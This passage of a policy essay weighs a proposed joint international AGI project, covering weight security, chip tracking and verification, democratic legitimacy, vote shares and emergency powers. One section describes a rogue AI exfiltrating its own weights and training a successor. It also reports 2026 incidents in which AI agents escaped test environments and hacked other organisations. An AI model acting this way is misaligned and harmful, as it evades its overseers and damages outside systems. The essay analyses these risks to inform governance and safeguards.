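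Khan was not from a member state either. He worked for a supplier. A joint AI project would have many suppliers, including the companies that train its models, build its data centres and maintain its chips. Limiting membership to trusted democracies would not make those suppliers careful.

URENCO's governments have since tightened their protection of its secrets. Its British operations now report security breaches to Britain's nuclear regulator and to the British, Dutch and German members of a joint working group, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. A joint AI project could do the same from the start, so that no member could hide a lapse from the others.

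### Secrets in files and secrets in people's heads

Khan left the Netherlands in 1975, and Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998. It first had to build factories and produce the material. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run them, so the owners would have much less time to respond.

On the other hand, a file is easier to secure than what a physicist remembers. A joint project would have both kinds of secret. Engineers could isolate the computers holding its weights, but its researchers would know its training methods and might change jobs. Those methods would help a rival build its own model even without the weights.

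A secret is more likely to leak the more people know it. Suppose each person independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing it on. The chance of a leak is then 39 per cent if 1,000 people know the secret (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰) and 2.5 per cent if only 50 do. If nine governments each add 20 auditors with full access to those 50 people, the total rises to 230 and the chance of a leak to about 11 per cent.

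That increase is one drawback of guarding against a takeover from inside. The project could reduce it by letting auditors study the weights only on its own isolated computers, with no way to copy them. The auditors might still learn some of the methods, but they would be unlikely to steal the model.

### Protecting weights from a state

RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Level 3 would probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, but stopping a determined state requires level 4 or 5. No company had reached level 3 when Belfield wrote in 2024. Companies still needed to improve a lot then, though they may have made progress since. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's conclusion that preventing well-resourced states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help.

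Governments know how to guard secrets more tightly, but their methods are unpleasant. Belfield describes staff working in cramped, sealed rooms without windows or personal phones. Vetting officers ask about their finances and sex lives, and staff may need permission to attend a conference abroad. He expects such rules to slow research and drive some people away, so a company is unlikely to adopt them unless its competitors must too. A joint project would remove this obstacle for the developers inside it by holding them all to the same rules.

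Many government facilities employ only citizens, and some require staff to have been born in the country. Applied to a joint project in the United States, such rules would exclude most of the staff and auditors its allies wanted to send. If each member vetted its own people instead, the project's security would depend on the most careless member's checks, much as Los Alamos relied on Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy. Requiring a second country to check every candidate for the most sensitive jobs would be slower but safer.

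Good procedures might also fail against better attackers. Miotti reports that Mythos broke into the National Security Agency's systems. If that is correct, it suggests that even experienced government agencies are poorly protected against today's best AI. The project with the strongest model can use it to find and repair such weaknesses first, as long as it stays ahead.

None of this prevents distillation, because the copier gets access to the model as a customer. The accounts that Anthropic complained about in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so no single account needed to look unusual. A joint project could stop distillation by refusing to sell access, but it would lose income. MacAskill's project would also sell access as a reward to countries that obey its limits on training, and the more access it gave them, the more chances someone would have to copy its models.

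### How long would a head start last?

Perfect security would not stop others from training a similar model independently. The MIRI researchers estimated that the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months. If it then published its model's weights, securing the best model would keep its abilities from criminals for only about that long.

The delay could be longer for particular abilities. An open-weight model might be nearly as good as the leading models at answering questions but much worse at carrying out a long cyber attack. Governments should care most about the dangerous abilities. Rivals also learn from the products that leading companies sell, so if a joint project kept its best models secret, others would have less to imitate and might fall further behind.

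An enforced ban on large training runs elsewhere could extend the lead further, but better methods would gradually weaken it. If a model takes *C* operations to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the same ability takes

*C* / *g*ᵗ

operations. Consider a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations now. The table uses the threefold yearly improvement that the MIRI researchers cite, and a faster sixfold improvement for comparison.

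| Years from now | Threefold improvement | Sixfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²² |

A thousand H100 chips working at half speed would need about 32 years to train this model today. If training became three times more efficient each year, they would need 48 days after five years. Those chips would cost about 31 million dollars at 2025 prices, which many companies and almost any government could afford. With sixfold yearly gains over the same period, 16 chips could train the model in about three months, and the MIRI treaty would let people keep that many outside monitored facilities.

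Any fixed limit on training will therefore eventually become too high. The required computation would fall below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations after 5.7 years of threefold annual improvement, or after 3.5 years of sixfold annual improvement. The limit of 10²⁷ in MacAskill's draft treaty would not prevent this training run even today. His project could lower the limit, but each reduction would affect more companies and universities and be harder to enforce.

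The calculation may exaggerate how fast outsiders would catch up. Efficiency has improved because many researchers ran experiments and often published the results. If a joint project employed the best of them and kept its methods secret, progress elsewhere might slow. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs, so they would be of little use to someone with a thousand chips. But outsiders could catch up faster by distilling a stronger model or by giving a weaker one more time to reason.

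The table also leaves out the leader's own progress. If the project used the same improvements and a hundred times as much computing power, it would still have a large advantage after five years. An outsider who had only reached the project's level of five years earlier would struggle to conquer its members. But an engineered virus would be just as deadly even if someone else had a better model. A monopoly would therefore protect its members against domination for longer than it protected anyone against terrorism, unless they used the time to build defences such as faster vaccine production.

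### Controlling the chips

Belfield proposes controlling the supply of chips. He compares training AI with enriching uranium, since each needs an input that is hard to produce. Many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the products that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In 2024 he and his colleagues estimated that the most advanced AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Controls on these chips would not affect ordinary phones and laptops.

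He proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would write common rules for safety and security, help countries benefit from AI, and check that governments and companies followed the rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries that produce advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to states the agency found compliant. Similarly, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only to countries that accept inspection.

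The agreement would develop in four stages:

- Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a register. Reports from just six companies would be enough to begin.
- Every seller and buyer records the transfer of a chip, so that auditors can trace a missing one to its last known holder.
- Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to check a chip's location or to disable it if it stops receiving an authorised signal.
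- Producing countries stop supplying large quantities to states that do not comply.

Refusing to sell new chips would be a strong threat because a stockpile soon becomes outdated. But old chips keep working, and better methods let the chips' owners do more with them each year. A state that lost access to new chips would fall behind the leaders but would still gain dangerous abilities.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, research into cheaper training and attempts to build independent chip industries. In 2024 he wrote that most assessments found smuggling small and insignificant. That is no longer convincing, given Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. A register started now would not include those chips until someone found them.

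Belfield expects that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want to import many chips, could also see the agreement as unfair and resent having to qualify. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. In that case, inspectors would have no access to the country whose secret projects those allies feared most. China could still regain access to advanced chips by accepting the rules, an option that current export controls don't offer.

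### What inspectors could detect

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart examine how governments could check one another's compliance. They assume that a rich, capable state is trying to cheat. The table covers the main methods they and Belfield discuss.

| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register with random audits | Missing chips and suspicious sales | Chips that never entered the register |
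| Visits and cameras in data centres | Removal or replacement of declared chips | Undeclared sites, and what software is running |
| Location checks built into chips | A chip far from where it should be | A chip whose secret key someone has copied |
| Records of computing jobs, partly repeated by inspectors | A large training run described as something else | Work in any chip-hours left unexplained |
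| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | Secret sites, false records and forbidden research | Projects whose few participants stay loyal |

Random audits could be small. If 1 per cent of registered chips had disappeared, checking 300 at random would find at least one missing about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the real chip abroad.

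Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of the work the chips could have done in 90 days. The remaining 2 per cent could amount to 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to break MIRI's limit but far below MacAskill's. A stricter limit would therefore require inspectors to account for more of the chips' work.

To verify the records, inspectors could repeat some of the jobs. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the software, which Scher and Thiergart consider a difficult requirement. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires much less. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow very little data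 in or out of the group.

Such a group, working at half speed, would need nearly 500 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, but only about six months to perform 10²⁴. Restricting connections would therefore work well against the enormous training runs that concern MacAskill, but enforcing MIRI's ban would also require other methods. The restrictions would also have to remain effective against new ways of training across distant sites, which may need much less communication.

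Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible if governments want it enough, although in 2024 most of the methods they describe still needed years of research. Physical inspections could begin at once and substitute for much of the missing technology. The obstacle is getting access for inspectors. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared for their trade secrets. He suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips in the largest data centres, to check whether anyone has tampered with their monitoring equipment.

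These methods rely on tracking chips from the factory, because a secret data centre may be hard to spot. They would work best as an early warning system. If inspectors found a thousand chips missing, they would not know whether somebody was training a forbidden model, but the members would know where to ask questions. The warning would come later if smaller training runs could do harm.

### When the AI itself gets out

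A rogue AI could act as both thief and independent builder. It might copy its own weights to outside computers and then train a successor. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough system could do this before its training is complete, so tests at the end of training would come too late.

In 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had escaped from inadequately isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The incidents show that leading companies unintentionally gave capable hacking systems a route to the internet, but not that an AI can keep running for long outside its developer's control.

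In October, 463 experts from 34 countries, including Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, responded with an open letter asking developers to disconnect models capable of cyber attacks from outside networks by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. They also proposed an international body that would set standards for safely giving such models more access. Developers would have to report all serious failures to this body, which would record them and eventually publish them.

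The letter blames some of the incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign it. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures, not signs of an existential danger. The two sides disagree about where AI is heading, but both think better engineering could have prevented at least some of the break-ins.

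A joint project might have contained the agents better because it would have had less reason to hurry. It could have kept tests offline until inspectors from several countries approved a network connection. But it would probably have hired the same engineers and used much of the same software. A realistic test of hacking ability also needs a network for the AI to attack. A secretive project might also have hidden its failures from other developers who could have learned from them. The scientists' proposal would bring many of the benefits of common standards while leaving the companies separate.

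A joint project would have a clearer advantage if it kept its most capable models for a small number of users. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, and each user receives 50 short pieces of text a second at four bytes each. A connection just large enough for a million simultaneous users could transmit all the weights in 83 minutes. One sized for a thousand users would take 58 days, which would give guards much longer to notice a theft by a spy or the model itself.

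Copied weights would still need chips to run. A register could help find an AI running on a large group of stolen or hijacked machines, but an escaped system might rent computers under a false name, just as the distillers used false names to open accounts with Anthropic. Cloud companies would have to know who all their customers were, including those who rented too little computing power to attract an inspector.

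## Would it answer to the people it affects?

A joint project could prevent theft, plots and takeover by any one member, and still serve undemocratic ends. Its members might lawfully use AI to spy on foreigners, or write global rules that mainly suit the members. The people affected would be protected only if they could find out what the project was doing, object, and make it stop.

### Dahl's doubts

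The political scientist Robert Dahl concluded in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that such organizations are not democratic and probably cannot be. His main concern was popular control, meaning that a government answers to its people, who decide important matters directly or through representatives.

A later article with almost the same title, *Can International Organisations Be Democratic?*, summarises his reasons before disputing his conclusion. Citizens delegate power to their governments, which delegate it again to international officials, leaving citizens with little influence on the final decision. Nothing at the international level gives them as much control as elections and parliaments do at home. Representation would also be unequal between countries. Most policies help some countries more than others, and people accept benefiting less more readily when they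 share an identity or political culture with those who benefit more.

Suppose a Dutch voter dislikes how a joint AI project is using its model. She can vote for another party, which might not enter government. The government sends a representative to the project's board, the board oversees a director, and the director's staff instruct the AI. Even if she and millions of others replaced their government over this one issue, the Netherlands would have only about 2 per cent of the votes in MacAskill's plan. A Nigerian voter would have no influence unless her government joined.

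The later article answers Dahl with his own concept of "polyarchy". He used the word for real political systems, which always fall short of ideal democracy but can be compared by how freely opponents compete for power and how many people can take part. National democracies, like international organisations, have long chains of delegation and unequal representation, so the article proposes judging international organisations as polyarchies too. It argues that the United Nations does fairly well, since its General Assembly gives every country an equal say and also hears from groups other than governments.

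This is a reasonable defence of the General Assembly, which mostly makes recommendations. It is a weaker defence of MacAskill's project, which might become the most powerful organisation in the world. Few countries would have much say in it, and no opposing group of members could outvote the United States.

*A comment on Dahl's skepticism* draws on the economist Albert Hirschman to argue that people don't need a vote in an organisation if they can easily leave it for a competitor. A country unhappy with one AI company can now buy from another. But if a joint project had a monopoly on AGI, a dissatisfied country could not buy anything equally good elsewhere or lawfully build its own. Outsiders would need a vote more as the monopoly became more complete.

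### A less demanding standard

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, agree that global democracy is out of reach because there is no worldwide political community to support it and many states are undemocratic. They ask what could give an international organisation the right to rule in the meantime.

Buchanan and Keohane don't think the consent of states is enough, since a dictatorship has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies counts for more. But a weak democracy may have no real choice about joining, and rich democracies answer to their own voters, whose interests may conflict with those of the world's poorest people. They therefore combine several conditions, which the last column of the table below applies to a joint AI project.

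| Condition | What it requires | How a joint AI project might do |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent | Democracies that respect rights keep supporting the organisation | Founders would agree at first, but leaving could cost them access to AGI |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights | Depends on what members do with the AI |
| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative is significantly better | A strong case against control by one country, a weaker one against well-regulated companies |
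| Integrity | Its conduct matches its stated aims and procedures | Critics could compare its conduct with the promise to benefit all humanity |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can get information and question its goals | Conflicts with the secrecy that security requires |

An organisation's claim to rule gets stronger as it meets more of these conditions. An organisation that fails one might still deserve support if the alternatives were bad enough.

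For Buchanan and Keohane, accountability requires a standard of conduct, information about whether officials meet it, and the power to penalise them if they don't. It also matters who has that power. They point out that the World Bank has traditionally been very accountable, but to its biggest donors. MacAskill's project would similarly be accountable to Washington, which would do little for people affected elsewhere, such as a farmer in Bangladesh.

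In the earlier example, ten democracies all consented to secretly reading foreigners' private messages. Buchanan and Keohane name physical security, liberty and subsistence as rights that almost everyone accepts. Privacy is not on that list, so the surveillance might pass their moral test, but it would still fail their overall standard because the governments hid it. Under this standard, openness provides much of the protection against undemocratic use, and openness would be especially difficult for a secure AI project.

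### How much has to be secret?

Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm. For example, negotiators may take more extreme positions when the public is watching. They still want organisations to publish information unless there is a very good reason not to, because more public discussion can correct the harm from too much openness, but people can't respond democratically to a decision they don't know about.

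That argument is weaker for AI. A project could keep its weights and training methods secret, since the release of dangerous weights could not be undone, and still publish how members voted, what rules its models follow, and which governments used the models and for what broad purposes. That information would not help a thief much. Details of a cyber operation might need to stay secret for longer, but independent inspectors could see them immediately and the treaty could set a date for publication.

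Outsiders may reasonably assume the worst about an organisation that refuses outside scrutiny, just as a buyer distrusts a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. Buchanan and Keohane add that officials behave better when many independent groups each know something about their work, because the officials cannot predict when somebody will combine that knowledge. A joint AI project might weaken this restraint, because it would employ many of the people able to understand its work, and its AI could help officials work out what their critics already knew.

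Written oversight procedures are not enough either, because the overseers may not follow them. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. According to Buchanan and Keohane, the most damning charge was that the UN's oversight bodies did not follow the UN's accountability rules.

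### India's votes and New Zealand's

MacAskill would divide the reserved tenth of the shares half equally and half by population. If there are *n* countries in good standing, one with a fraction *f* of their combined population gets

5/*n* + 5*f* per cent.

India has about 18 per cent of the world's people. With 190 countries in good standing, it would get 5/190 + 5 × 0.18, or 0.93 per cent. The eight smaller founders would average 1.9 per cent each. The table assumes that they divide their shares equally and that all reserved shares carry votes. It leaves out the 23 per cent of shares on sale, because nobody knows who would buy them.

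| | Share of world population | Share of votes | Votes relative to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 52% | 12 times |
| New Zealand | 0.065% | 1.9% | 29 times |
| India | 18% | 0.93% | 0.05 times |
| All 54 African states | 19% | 2.4% | 0.12 times |

If the smaller founders held equal shares, New Zealand, with about five million people, would have twice as many votes as India. It would probably invest less than the average founder, which would make its share smaller. Each American would have about 240 times the voting weight of each Indian, regardless of how the smaller founders divided their shares.

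Forethought rejects giving each country one vote, partly because citizens of small states would have a hundredfold advantage, which it calls "very non-democratic". MacAskill's plan would create a larger inequality in the opposite direction.

India could buy more shares, but its influence would then depend on its wealth. The nine founders could still outvote it if they agreed with one another, because together they would have 67 per cent of the votes, just above the two-thirds needed for major decisions. They could amend the treaty even if every other country joined, bought all the remaining shares and voted together against them.

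MacAskill admits that the choice of founders is unjust, but he accepts it because he thinks the likely alternative is one country making all the decisions. Forethought adds that a campaign for global democracy might lead the United States to reject a shared project. It also points out that most beings whose interests matter, including future generations and animals, would have no vote under either arrangement.

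The feasibility argument is serious, and it resembles Buchanan and Keohane's condition of comparative benefit. But it justifies only as much inequality as the United States would insist on, and the United States might demand a majority without caring whether its eight partners could outvote India. The point about future generations is much weaker. A global democracy would also leave many people out, but that is no reason to give living Indians less say.

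### Giving outsiders a say

Raising the threshold for major decisions from two-thirds to 70 per cent would help, because the founders would then need at least three percentage points of the vote from other countries. The United States would keep its majority on everything else. Outsiders could also have a council, with seats for each region, that could block decisions directly affecting them, such as a ruling that a country is no longer in good standing.

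Some of those seats would go to dictatorships. Buchanan and Keohane oppose requiring every state's consent because it would give tyrannies a veto. Having the council decide by majority vote, and only on a short list of subjects, would reduce that danger.

MacAskill offers outsiders more in benefits than in votes. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the members promise to give outsiders part of the profits and a fair share of newly valuable resources, and not to use AI to persecute people. These benefits could matter more to a poor country than 1 per cent of the votes. But the members would decide whether they had kept their promises and whether a country still qualified. A government might worry about losing its income if it complained too much. The promises would be worth more if outsiders could take the project to an independent court.

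A parliamentary assembly could question the director in public, inspect secret files and refuse funding. *The Inconveniences of Transnational Democracy* (2007) argues for a powerful parliamentary body at the World Trade Organization. Critics of such proposals often warn that public participation would stop leaders from delivering the organisation's benefits. The article compares this warning to older arguments for keeping ordinary people out of politics.

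People would give the same warning about an AI project, with some justification when a decision is urgent or secret. If the assembly drew its members only from the founders' parliaments, it would answer to the same voters as the board, so it would also need members from countries outside the project. Those members would have to read secret documents under the same controls as auditors.

### Forty citizens in Lausanne

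Citizens' assemblies choose members by lottery, so that ordinary people can study a question and make recommendations. In November 2025 the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Geneva held one on AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how they chose the members.

The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 people completed a survey and 177 offered to attend the assembly for four days. The organisers then drew 40 of the volunteers by a weighted lottery, which gave some a higher chance so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views. The weighting partly corrected the bias among volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44 per cent of those who answered the survey, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of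 the assembly.

The members spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion. Over two weekends they wrote 20 proposals, which had no legal force. These included a federal AI office, long-term research funding, support for people changing careers and labels for work made by humans. The members also wanted to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves.

The trial shows that people without special expertise can agree on a detailed set of proposals about AI in four days. It is weaker evidence about whether they could oversee a secret international project, because the members came from one region of one country and did not have to weigh classified evidence or decide whether to stop a training run.

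Larger assemblies have worked across borders. An opinion article in Fortune (2023) cites the Conference on the Future of Europe of 2021–22, which had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens and an online platform in many languages. The article describes a possible global assembly that would agree on the boundaries of AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies worked out detailed policies. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), wants a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help slow the development of dangerous AI.

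Choosing an assembly by lottery would change who has influence. An assembly of 100 people that reflected the world's population would have about 18 Indians, four Americans and probably no New Zealanders. Even in an assembly of 1,000, an adult's chance of selection would be roughly one in six million, and people who weren't selected couldn't vote the members out. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* argues that Landemore's wider proposal to replace elected politicians would take the democracy out of democracy. That objection has less force against an assembly that works alongside elected governments.

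An assembly would be most useful for choosing principles, because that can wait a few months. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 randomly chosen Americans serve for two years, after three months of training. They would select three model specifications, which Frazier calls "constitutions", and companies would have to use one of them to win certain federal contracts. A joint project could let a similar council, drawn from the whole world, make the final choice among several drafts of the rules for the project's model, which would give the council real power without showing it the weights.

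### Whom would people trust?

The Swiss organisers' survey asked whom people trusted to develop and use AI responsibly, and who should have the main responsibility for governing it.

| Organisation | High trust | Should have main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 57% | not listed |
| Swiss authorities | 42% | 31% |
| European Union | 27% | 8% |
| International organisations | 27% | 7% |
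| Technology companies | 10% | 6% |

Another 17 per cent wanted independent bodies to be mainly responsible, and 27 per cent did not know. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and a university ran the survey, which may have inflated support for universities. The questions were about AI in general, not superintelligence or a joint project.

*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes an American survey in which people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. Democrats and independents were significantly less likely to trust the federal government, perhaps because Republicans controlled it.

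The two surveys suggest that a joint project would gain more trust by giving independent scientists real authority than by adding government representatives, but neither is evidence of strong public demand for international control. Popularity is also different from legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between having the right to rule and being widely believed to have it, and very persuasive AI might make it much easier for a project to gain that belief than the right itself.

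### A charter that expires

MacAskill's plan would postpone the hardest questions about fairness by making its charter temporary, as Intelsat's first treaty was. Forethought argues that people will design better permanent institutions after more thought and with help from advanced AI. A temporary charter would also give excluded countries a date on which they could ask for more.

The deadline is weaker than it looks. It depends partly on when AGI arrives, and under Forethought's draft an expert committee would decide when that had happened, if necessary, so whoever appointed the committee could influence the date. The founders could also amend the deadline, and the draft does not specify what happens if the members miss it.

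That omission could decide the outcome. If the old rules stayed in force, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every new proposal. If the project instead lost its authority to train or deploy models, the United States would have a strong reason to compromise, but other countries could threaten to let the deadline pass. A middle course would keep essential services running but forbid new training until the members agreed. Regular votes to renew the treaty would also help, because countries could withdraw their consent before the final deadline.

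### Emergency powers

Suppose terrorists release an engineered virus. The members let the project's AI search private messages worldwide for the people responsible, and stop publishing how governments use the AI. They also let a committee of three act without a vote for 90 days. Most people might support these measures, and they might save millions of lives.

After 90 days the AI has found some of the attackers, but officials believe others are still free, so the members renew the powers. Three months later there is a new threat, and the evidence for it is secret. Each renewal seems reasonable, and nobody needs to have planned a dictatorship. Egypt's government declared a state of emergency after gunmen killed President Sadat in 1981 and kept it in place until 2012.

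A time limit does little if renewal is easy. If each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of passing, 90-day powers will last about five years on average. At 70 per cent, they will last about ten months. MacAskill's list of major decisions does not mention emergency powers, so the United States might be able to renew them alone. The treaty should require a larger majority for each renewal. Similarly, South Africa's constitution lets a simple majority of the National Assembly extend a state of emergency once, but requires 60 per cent for any further extension.

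Foreigners would have no vote on renewal even though the AI was reading their messages, so a council of outside regions should also have to consent after the first 90 days. Independent inspectors would need to see the secret evidence, because otherwise the committee could justify its powers with claims nobody else could check.

All of this assumes that the members could still enforce a refusal. Forethought warns that after a fast enough intelligence explosion, the project might return power to others, but only if it chose to. The emergency committee's access to the model should therefore end automatically unless enough countries sign a renewal, so that returning power requires no action by the people who hold it. But ending access would not erase the messages the committee had collected or disband a robot army it had built. The treaty would also have to limit what the committee could collect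 and build during the emergency, while the other members were still strong enough to enforce those limits.

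## Could such a body be agreed in time?

A treaty's safeguards depend on governments signing it before somebody builds AGI without a treaty. Nobody knows how long they have. If, for illustration, AGI had a 15 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, a treaty that took three years to negotiate, as Intelsat's first agreement did, would have about a 61 per cent chance of coming first (0.85³). Intelsat's permanent rules took effect twelve years after Kennedy asked how to win the space race, and governments founded the IAEA eleven years after the UN first took up atomic energy. A treaty that took that long would have a 14 to 17 per cent chance of coming first.

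Intelsat's first agreement came quickly because the United States wanted it. A joint AI project would need the same enthusiasm from the United States, since American companies own most of the world's AI chips.

### What partners could offer Washington

MacAskill lists several things that partners could offer the United States in Forethought's plan, the simplest of which is money. If the largest training run costs a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, as he expects from current trends, the eight other founders would pay about 150 billion dollars for their 15 per cent. That is a large sum for governments, but American developers can raise comparable amounts without giving anyone control. According to Aaron Day, Anthropic raised about 81 billion dollars in its November share sale.

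The United States also has little financial reason to accept the plan. With 52 per cent of the shares, it would earn more than it would from its own project only if the joint project made almost twice as much profit (1 ÷ 0.52 = 1.92). The larger training runs MacAskill describes might make this possible, but a president would probably need a reason other than profit to agree.

Partners could also offer talent. MacAskill thinks foreign researchers may become reluctant to help build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. He also expects an international project to attract leading American researchers who might refuse to work for their own government, and to make them more willing to accept strict security. This is plausible, but Washington has not seemed very worried about losing foreign researchers. Its June order against Anthropic's models also covered foreigners living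 in the United States, according to the European AI Forum, an industry group.

A secure supply of chips is the best offer allies could make to the United States. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could give the project priority for chips and chip-making machines, help manufacturers to expand, and refuse to supply countries that broke the rules. But the United States has already begun to organise this without sharing control of AI. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing the minerals, energy, chips and computing that AI needs. Japan, South Korea and Australia were among the first to sign. If allies promise their supply chains to the United States in a separate agreement, they will have less to offer in return for votes in the project.

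MacAskill's last offer is protection against concentration of power. Members of Congress who fear a president with his own AGI might value this a great deal, but the president, who would have to negotiate the treaty, might not.

### What partners could threaten

Allies could also try to penalize the United States for proceeding alone. Their strongest threat is for the Netherlands to withhold ASML's chip-making machines. But a Dutch embargo would take effect slowly, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they have. The Netherlands would have to cut off TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to hurt the American companies that buy its chips. ASML also needs American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, which Washington could withhold in return. The embargo might delay America's expansion by a year or two, but it would do little against a project that already had the chips to finish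 AGI.

Closing markets is more credible, at least for the European Union. Its AI Act already allows the European Commission to fine the developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and to order a dangerous model off the market. European businesses would lose useful tools, but they could fall back on open-weight models, including Chinese ones not far behind the American leaders. The United States could retaliate with tariffs or by cutting off other technology.

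MacAskill also suggests that allies could build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that competes with Boeing. In principle this would be their most persuasive threat, because a country with its own AGI would not need a share of America's, but building one requires far more computing power than any American ally is now assembling.

His other suggestions are weaker. Democracies could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, but the researchers might move permanently or change nationality. Allies could threaten to supply China instead, to sell it model weights or, in the extreme, to attack American data centres. Carrying out any of these threats would create the kind of danger a joint project is supposed to prevent, so Washington would have good reason to doubt them.

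MacAskill concedes that many of these threats seem far-fetched today, but he replies that governments facing the loss of all their power might behave very differently. He adds that a weak threat may be enough because his plan requires little of the United States. Washington might accept the plan because it could still settle most questions alone, but for the same reason the plan would give its allies little protection. If they asked for more, such as control over who may use the newest model, they would need stronger threats.

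### The best moment may be too late

Forethought distinguishes two situations. In the first, American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet. Sharing the cost is then relatively attractive, but they have little reason to create such an unusual organisation. In the second, they think an intelligence explosion may be close. MacAskill thinks the first situation is more likely, but that a joint project is more likely to come out of the second.

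If he is right, governments will be most willing to agree when they have the least time. They would need to choose auditors, split keys and install shutdown switches while the leading companies were close to AGI. This is a good reason to draft treaties now, as MacAskill has done. But American leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion may conclude that sole control is too valuable to share, or that sharing would slow them down while China caught up.

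Other countries have a simpler reason to join, since the alternative might be no control over AGI and no guaranteed share of its benefits. But they would be paying for data centres in a country that has recently cut foreigners off from its best models, and their citizens might object to buying 15 per cent of a project that someone else runs. China would have to give up its largest training runs in return for shares in an organisation led by its main rival. It might prefer its own organisation, which it set up in July 2026.

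### Two groups of countries

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Arab48, an Arabic news site, also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Serbia and Belarus, and reports that ten of the founders are African. China had first proposed the organisation a year earlier, so it took much less time than Intelsat to get from proposal to signed treaty.

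The organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua does not mention inspections, shared models or limits on training. An organisation with those aims is far easier to found than one that could inspect Chinese laboratories, so this one's quick start is weak evidence that China would accept a stronger body. The new organisation does give China a place to write standards with countries that MacAskill's founding group would leave out.

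The other group formed in September around Norway and Finland's call for an international institution that could verify compliance. Reports of its size differ. The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September has 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the president of the European Commission. That makes 20 countries and the Commission, the same count as in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counted 21 countries. Another country may have joined, since the call was still open for signature, or Finland may have been counted twice.

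The 20 signatories include Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, so they are not a coalition of democracies. Kazakhstan also helped to found the Shanghai organisation, and other countries will want to join both groups too. That is sensible for a country that needs American chips and Chinese trade, but it could become difficult if the United States made access to technology depend on staying out of Chinese institutions.

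### From September to Paris

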